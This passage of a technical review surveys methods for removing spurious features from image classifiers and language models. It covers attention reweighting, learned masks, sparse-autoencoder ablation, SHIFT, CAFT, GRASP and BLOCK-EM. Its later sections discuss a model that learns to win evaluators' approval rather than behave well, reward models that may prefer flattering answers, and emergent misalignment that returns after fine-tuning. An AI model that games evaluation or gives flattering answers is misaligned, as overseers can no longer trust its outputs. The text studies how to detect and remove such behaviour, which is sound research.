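| Waterbird on land | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 0, 6 | 0, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before pooling, an activation's position shows whether it comes from the bird. After pooling, the 4 in the first row combines 1 from the bird and 3 from the water. The average of map 1 is higher for a landbird on water than for a waterbird on land, so no threshold on that average separates landbirds from waterbirds. Chew and Wang argue that DFR then can't keep the bird signal in such a unit without also keeping the water signal.

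A last layer can also subtract one unit from another. Three times the second average minus the first gives 2 for both waterbirds and 0 for both landbirds. DFR could therefore solve this example perfectly with two mixed units, by using map 1, which contains more water, to cancel the water in map 2. This may be why DFR can keep units with high spurious scores and still improve accuracy. Le and colleagues likewise suggest that DFR works by changing how units combine.

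Subtraction fails if both maps mix bird and water in the same proportion. It is also harder in practice because DFR must estimate hundreds or thousands of weights from a small set of noisy images.

### Deep attention reweighting

Chew and Wang's method, DAR, keeps the features apart by weighting positions before pooling. It has three steps:

1. Train a convolutional network with ERM.
2. Replace average pooling with an attention module.
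3. Freeze the rest of the network and train the module and a new last layer on a small balanced set, which has 1,000 images in the experiments.

With $A[j,p]$ for the activation of map $j$ at position $p$, the pooled value is

$$h[j]=\sum_p a[j,p]\,A[j,p]$$

Average pooling gives every position the same weight $a$. DAR computes the weights from the activations, so they can change with the bird's location in each image. It compares each position's activations with a learned query vector, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1.

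Suppose the query in the example is (−1, 2). The waterbird's activations, (2, 2), then score −2 + 4 = 2, the water's activations, (6, 2), score −6 + 4 = −2, and empty positions score 0. For a waterbird on water, the softmax gives the bird's position 98% of the weight. The pooled value of map 1 is 2.07 for a waterbird on water, 1.76 for a waterbird on land, 0.72 for a landbird on water and 0 for a landbird on land. A threshold of 1 on map 1 alone now separates waterbirds from landbirds, although water still adds a little to the pooled value.

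The real module has several queries and two attention layers, the first of which adapts the queries to the image. The module receives no positional information, so its attention weights depend only on content.

To measure mixing, Chew and Wang used dominoes with a handwritten digit above a photograph from one of ten classes. The digit matched the class in 95% of the training images. They replaced the photograph with one from another image and recorded the change in the network's output, $E_{\text{core}}$, then did the same for the digit, $E_{\text{spu}}$. The core effect percentage (CEP) is the average of

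$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}$$

If swapping the photograph changes the output by 3 and swapping the digit changes it by 1, the value is 75%.

In the ERM network, most feature maps had a CEP near 50%, so both halves affected them. Individual positions within the maps often had a CEP close to 0% or 100%, but the units were mixed again after pooling. This is direct evidence that the features were spatially separate before pooling.

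| Network | CEP of the output |
|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra layer | 83.0% |
| DFR, last convolutional layer also retrained | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| ERM trained without the correlation | 95.6% |

DFR did not completely remove the digit's influence, and retraining more of the network helped only a little. DAR came close to matching a network trained on data where the digit was never useful for the task.

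The accuracy gains on six benchmarks are smaller. All networks are ResNet-18s without pretraining. The figures are minority-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on all test images that break the correlation. This measure is less strict than worst-group accuracy. Spuco-Animals has two types of bird and two sizes of dog on different backgrounds, and UrbanCars has several spurious cues per image.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
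|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR beat DFR on every dataset, by 1.2 to 4.0 points, though with three runs per method the gain on CelebA could be due to chance. On coloured digits, where the two features share every pixel, DAR did about as well as DFR.

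The small gain on Waterbirds is harder to explain, since the bird and background occupy different parts of the image. Perhaps the activations over the bird already contained information about the background, in which case choosing positions could not remove it. Networks without pretraining may also have learned to recognize the birds poorly. Chew and Wang measured CEP only on the dominoes, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

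### Masks that the network learns for itself

DAR needs balanced data to learn which positions matter, but *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, ICCV 2025) uses only class labels. At each of several stages of a convolutional network, a small additional network produces a mask of zeros and ones that deletes some positions from the feature maps. AIM then merges the masked maps, starting from the last stage, and classifies the result.

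For the bird datasets, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i \mathcal L^{(i)}_{\text{cls}}+6\sum_i (r_i-\tau_i)^2$$

The first term is the classification loss at each masked stage $i$, so every mask has to keep enough evidence to recognise the class. The second term pulls the share of positions kept, $r_i$, towards a target $\tau_i$, which falls gradually from 100% to 25% or 35% during training.

The table compares an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny with two versions of AIM. Version A masks the last two stages, with a target of keeping 25% of the positions, and version B masks the last three, with a target of 35%. Each entry gives accuracy, then the share of Grad-CAM heat on the bird. For Waterbirds, the table gives worst-group accuracy. In TravelingBirds, backgrounds predict the species in training but not in testing.

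| Dataset | Ordinary | AIM, version A | AIM, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% correlation | 81.6%, 68.3% | 92.7%, 75.0% | 90.7%, 63.0% |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation | 39.6%, 57.2% | 74.0%, 58.0% | 77.1%, 57.2% |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5%, 74.4% | 77.4%, 85.0% | 71.5%, 72.6% |

Version B raised accuracy by 9 to 38 points, while the share of Grad-CAM heat on the bird stayed the same or fell. Accuracy therefore improved without the maps becoming more plausible.

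At 100% correlation, the images and labels alone are not enough to identify the bird as the intended feature. The additional information probably comes from the ImageNet weights, which are already biased toward objects, and from the limit on how many positions the network may keep. A compact object fits within that limit, although a small piece of lake would too.

Alshami and colleagues argue that the masks make the network inherently interpretable, since a deleted position cannot contribute to the answer. But a position the mask keeps can carry information from elsewhere in the image. The mask network also receives a summary of the whole image, so the shape of the mask could depend on the background too.

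### Muting units with a sparse autoencoder

Masks over positions cannot separate features in the same place. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for separate directions in the representation. It is a small network that turns each representation $x$ into a longer list of hidden activations $h$, most of them near zero, and reconstructs $x$ from them. It minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j|h_{ij}|$$

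where $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction for image $i$ and $M$ is the number of images. The second term penalises activity, so the autoencoder tends to describe each image with a few hidden units. Researchers also apply this technique to language models.

In the pooling example, a waterbird on water has the representation (4, 2), the sum of (1, 1) for the bird and (3, 1) for the water. If each part had its own hidden unit, muting the water unit would leave (1, 1). The representation of a landbird on water would become (0, 0), the same as that of a landbird on land.

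In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a classifier's representation. They then use a few labelled images to correlate each hidden unit with the presence of the spurious feature, and mute the 1% with the highest correlations. The classifier's original last layer then classifies the reconstruction. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

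| Network and dataset | Before | DFR, 25 | Muting, 25 | DFR, 200 | Muting, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Muting works best when labels are scarce, because it ranks units instead of fitting a new last layer. On the ResNet-50, it worked almost as well with labelled images from only one class. With AlexNet and 200 labels per group, DFR did better than muting on both datasets.

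Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed roughly level until they muted more than 70% of the hidden units. They take this as a sign that shortcut and intended features are stably separated. But the result also means that most hidden units have little effect on the classifier, so comparing it with the result of muting random units would help show how much the ranking contributes.

The sparsity penalty does not guarantee separate units for bird and water. Suppose each hidden unit's direction has length 1. Describing (4, 2) with separate bird and water units requires a total activity of 1.41 + 3.16 ≈ 4.58, while a single unit for the combination requires 4.47. Since 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, the autoencoder could reduce total activity by learning the combination. Muting that unit would then remove the bird as well as the water.

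*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) applies the idea to CLIP. Its method, DIAL, finds the hidden units that match a text description of the spurious feature. It then subtracts the part of the representation that lies along those units' directions, rather than muting the units themselves, and does so only for images it identifies as probably affected.

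Subtraction worked better than muting in their comparison, perhaps because muting leaves behind parts of the spurious feature that other units carry. But subtraction can damage the intended feature. In the pooling example, removing the direction (3, 1) eliminates the water but changes the bird's (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.6), less than half its original length.

With a large CLIP model, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 85.2% on CelebA and from 31.9% to 68.7% on Waterbirds. With a smaller CLIP model, it reached 52.8% on Waterbirds, while a simpler method that averages text prompts reached 60.3%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture.

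### Positions, directions and remaining information

A spatial correction, whether DAR's attention or a Grad-CAM loss, can help when the features occupy different places and the activations there have not already mixed them. A correction to units instead requires the features to lie along different directions in the representation. Coloured digits can meet this requirement even though colour and shape share the same pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues recovered shape from the representation with nearly optimal accuracy, even from networks whose worst-group accuracy was initially 0%.

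A network can produce a correct map and a correct decision while its final representation still contains the shortcut's information. In the pooling example, the new last layer multiplies the averages by −1 and 3. Grad-CAM divides these weights by 2, the number of positions, so the heat is (−2 + 6)/2 = 2 on the waterbird and (−6 + 6)/2 = 0 on the water. An explanation loss would have nothing to correct. But the first average minus the second is still 2 for every water background and 0 for every land background, so a new last layer could use the shortcut again, as in the first toy network.

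Few of these studies directly measured what remained of the spurious feature. Chew and Wang came closest by swapping that feature and recording how units and outputs changed, but only on the dominoes. The neuron spurious score measures where units respond, and eX2L's divergences compare only average representations. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to decode the intended feature, not the spurious one. The evidence for AIM consists of accuracy and maps, and Ahsan and colleagues relied on accuracy alone.

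Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested image search, measuring how unevenly the top 1,000 results represented each gender. DIAL lowered this skew from 0.30 to 0.11, so the results from the corrected representations were still uneven, though much less than before.

Chew and Wang also trained DAR's attention module to recognise the digit instead of the photograph, using the same frozen network. The CEP of the output fell to 6.1%, so the digit almost entirely determined the answer. The feature maps had kept the spurious feature, and DAR had only prevented most of it from reaching the last layer.

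## Removing unintended features from language models

Language models learn shortcuts too, but text has no image regions for Grad-CAM to mark. A hidden intention, for instance, can affect the wording of a whole passage. Researchers therefore attribute a model's answer to internal features, often the hidden units of a sparse autoencoder, and remove the features they consider unintended. Ahsan and colleagues needed a few images labelled for the spurious feature to choose which units to mute in image classifiers. Some language-model methods are meant to work without such labels.

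### Classifiers that agree on every available example

Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same answer to every input in it. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on factual statements that people can check. It might learn to recognise whether a statement is true, or whether people would believe it. These two rules differ only on statements that people get wrong. They are behaviourally identical on the training data, so the labels cannot determine which one the classifier learns.

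This is the perfectly correlated Waterbirds problem, but with no easy way to build a balanced test set. It matters to alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems do what their designers intend, because a model that only learned to look good to its evaluators could pass every test they are able to grade. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) cite a similar concern in *Sparse Feature Circuits* about training on human feedback, where an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour may predict the reward equally well. If a model that learned the desirable behaviour and one that learned to win approval give the same outputs, researchers have to tell them apart by the features that produce those outputs.

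### SHIFT and the biographies

Marks and colleagues tested this idea on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the averaged activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

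Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) first estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects the classifier's loss. The exact effect is the change in the loss $m$ when the feature's activation $a$ is set to zero, but measuring this for every feature would be slow. A quicker estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient of $m$ with respect to $a$, much as Grad-CAM does. This estimate fails where $m$ has levelled off. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1, then stays constant. At $a=2$ the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0, although removing the feature would lower $m$ by 1.

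Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at $N$ points between zero and the current activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a)=-a\cdot\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{ka/N}$$

Marks and colleagues used ten points. In the example, the gradient is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five, so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

This step left 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including one that responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". SHIFT then sets the irrelevant features to zero. An optional last step retrains the linear classifier on the original, biased data.

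| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining result is the most informative. Gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so the new classifier could have learned the same shortcut if gender had remained easy to read from the activations. Few of the image studies tested a corrected representation this way. Some gender information may have survived, because SHIFT leaves in place the 1–15% of variance in the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

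The evidence for human judgement is weaker. Marks and colleagues point out that removing the features they chose by judgement gave the same average accuracy as removing features chosen with balanced labels. But both methods chose 55 features from the same 67, so their choices shared at least 43. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would show how much the judgements contributed. However, the human choice did score 13 points higher on the worst group.

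The method also depends on features that people can understand. Human raters gave the most influential autoencoder features an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

### A shortcut made of single words

Critics later repeated the experiment and argued that Bias in Bios is too simple to validate SHIFT. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) before the model uses any context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of SHIFT's success therefore required only features that detect individual words, such as "she".

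The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on an early layer of the same model. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, but without needing an autoencoder. At the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, so the accuracy of this method depends on the choice of layer.

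An advantage of SHIFT is that inspecting features can reveal that gender is the problem, whereas deleting words requires already knowing it. Here, though, a list of the most influential words would probably have revealed it too. Without rejecting the method, the critics argue that the experiment provides little evidence about features that no single word expresses, such as whether a reward model prefers correct answers or flattering ones.

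Such features may also be harder to inspect. A feature for "true" and one for "believed by well-informed people" would respond to almost the same texts, so someone reading those texts could not easily tell which feature was which. They would then face the same problem in choosing between two features as in choosing between two classifiers.

### From human judgement to a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. They extended it to product reviews and to Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, and replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

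$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. In the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The automatic judge agreed only moderately with human labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after the researchers refined the judge's instructions using those same labels. The judge tended to miss features related to a concept. In the knee X-rays, by contrast, a region either contained a hospital tag or didn't, so Koebler and colleagues could check their model's output against a clear answer.

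Karvonen and colleagues also offer a faster version that needs no judge. It trains a classifier to predict the spurious label and removes the features that contribute most to that classifier. *SAEBench* (2025) includes this kind of test in a standard set of benchmarks, and *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses it to compare autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The score measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates two known concepts, but it no longer tests whether SHIFT can find an unintended feature that nobody has labelled, which was its original purpose.

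### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts while the model is still learning. It finds candidate directions in the activations with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis (PCA), which extracts the main directions of variation. People interpret the candidates and select the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, CAFT replaces each activation vector $h$ at the chosen layers with

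$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concepts. The later layers receive nothing along those directions, so the model has to lower its loss in some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues first tested CAFT on multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious cue predicted the right answer in every training example. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but the training data also linked gender to profession. In another, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to learn to answer only one of them. The test data reversed the correlation. Ordinary fine-tuning generalised incorrectly on the pronoun task and on most pairs of topics. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and autoencoder features worked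 better than PCA. CAFT failed on one pair, subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not find features that separated the two.

They also applied CAFT to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws began to give harmful advice on questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an educational explanation for its flaws. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) interpret this as shortcut learning, because every training example combined the task of writing insecure code with the persona of a malicious programmer.

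With PCA, CAFT reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model, though both still wrote insecure code. Two controls make this result more convincing than many of the image experiments. Models trained on fewer insecure examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote insecure code equally often, so CAFT did more than limit learning. The directions people selected also reduced misalignment more than random directions or the strongest ones did.

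Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that CAFT depends on finding interpretable directions and takes a lot of manual work. They expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better against emergent misalignment when such examples are available. CAFT also doesn't determine what the model learns instead, which could be another unintended rule.

They also warn that the projection may not remove the concept completely. If the selected direction is 10 degrees away from the one that carries the concept, sin 10°, or about 17%, of the signal remains. When the concept predicts every training label, the model can recover it with a weight about six times larger.

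### Blocking new reliance on a feature

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that removing a concept from the activations also removes any legitimate use of it. Their method, GRASP, instead tries to stop fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the concept. It uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to each of many weight matrices.

GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally. From the addition to each matrix, it extracts the strongest pair of directions, $v$ for the input and $u$ for the output, which together describe the largest single component of the change. It then discards this fine-tuned model and starts again, removing that component from every gradient $g$:

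$$g'=g-\langle g,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

Suppose the original weights have a component of 2 along this pair, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 5. GRASP keeps it near 2, so the model can still use the concept as it did before fine-tuning.

GRASP does not use labels for the unintended feature. It assumes that this feature produces the strongest consistent change in the weights, because an intended task such as writing code consists of many subtasks that change the weights in different directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the method finds the spurious feature if this assumption holds. As with RSC and *MaskTune*, the outside information is an assumption about which feature is strongest. Even harmless training data produces a weight change with a strongest component, so the calculation alone cannot show that the component is spurious.

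The table compares methods on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last column gives the share of held-out coding tasks on which the model wrote insecure code, which fine-tuning had trained it to do.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
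| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP preserved more task performance than CAFT did. Its misalignment rate was only half a percentage point lower than the PCA version's, a difference of about four of the 800 test answers. The gap was larger between GRASP and the labelled direction, which came from comparing activations for aligned and misaligned answers. With that direction, most of the misalignment returned in the second epoch.

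Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on financial advice from Reddit, with right-leaning posts making up 70% of the data. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the financial advice, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so GRASP reduced the damage to the intended task but did not prevent it.

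Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that removing a "persona" subspace, a small set of directions, from a model's activations during fine-tuning prevented misaligned answers, but removing it from the weight gradients did not. Nadaf defined the subspace before fine-tuning by comparing a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations on identical responses after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. When the model was fine-tuned on bad advice, removing this subspace from the activations throughout cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace from the gradients had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

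The choice of directions may explain the conflict. GRASP uses directions from the weight changes that made a model misaligned. Nadaf took directions from activations and translated them into weight directions, which overlapped with the direction of misalignment no more than expected by chance. The directions in which a model represents a persona may therefore differ from those in which fine-tuning changes its weights.

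### How the removed feature returns

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty that closely resembles an explanation loss. They add to the ordinary loss

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of autoencoder feature $k$ in the model during fine-tuning and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original model on the same text. If a feature rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9, and if it falls to 1, the penalty is 0. A matching term covers features whose decrease goes with misalignment.

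This target, unlike a mask, comes from a causal test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept a feature only if strengthening it made the original model misaligned and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) show in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that attribution is a good way to find candidates for such tests. They compared the 100 features whose attributions differed most between aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts with the 100 whose activations differed most between an aligned and a misaligned model. More features in the first group could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. Both studies needed examples of the bad behaviour, so these procedures cannot find a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

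BLOCK-EM reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by 4%, averaged over six kinds of training data. Misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the behaviour was now passing through other features or layers. Masking an image classifier's strongest cue could similarly lead it to rely on other unintended cues.

Stopping fine-tuning early is a simpler defence against emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases it avoided the misalignment completely while retaining over 90% of task performance. In the comparison above, CAFT retained 90% to 93% of ordinary fine-tuning's score on the coding task. The models and tests differ, but any method that removes features should beat early stopping on the same model. Early stopping did not help with bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared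 early and could not be separated from learning the task.

Nadaf tested more directly what remains after a correction. Removing the persona subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited a model's weights to remove the subspace, then added the persona back to the activations at increasing strengths. Misalignment reappeared at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of their content lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have removed.

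Even the projection that eliminated misalignment during fine-tuning did not isolate the unintended feature, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. Part of this drop comes from how the task was scored, since the same alignment ratings determine both results. But giving reckless advice in one field may be part of the persona that Nadaf removed, in which case no projection could remove the persona without also removing the model's ability to do the task.
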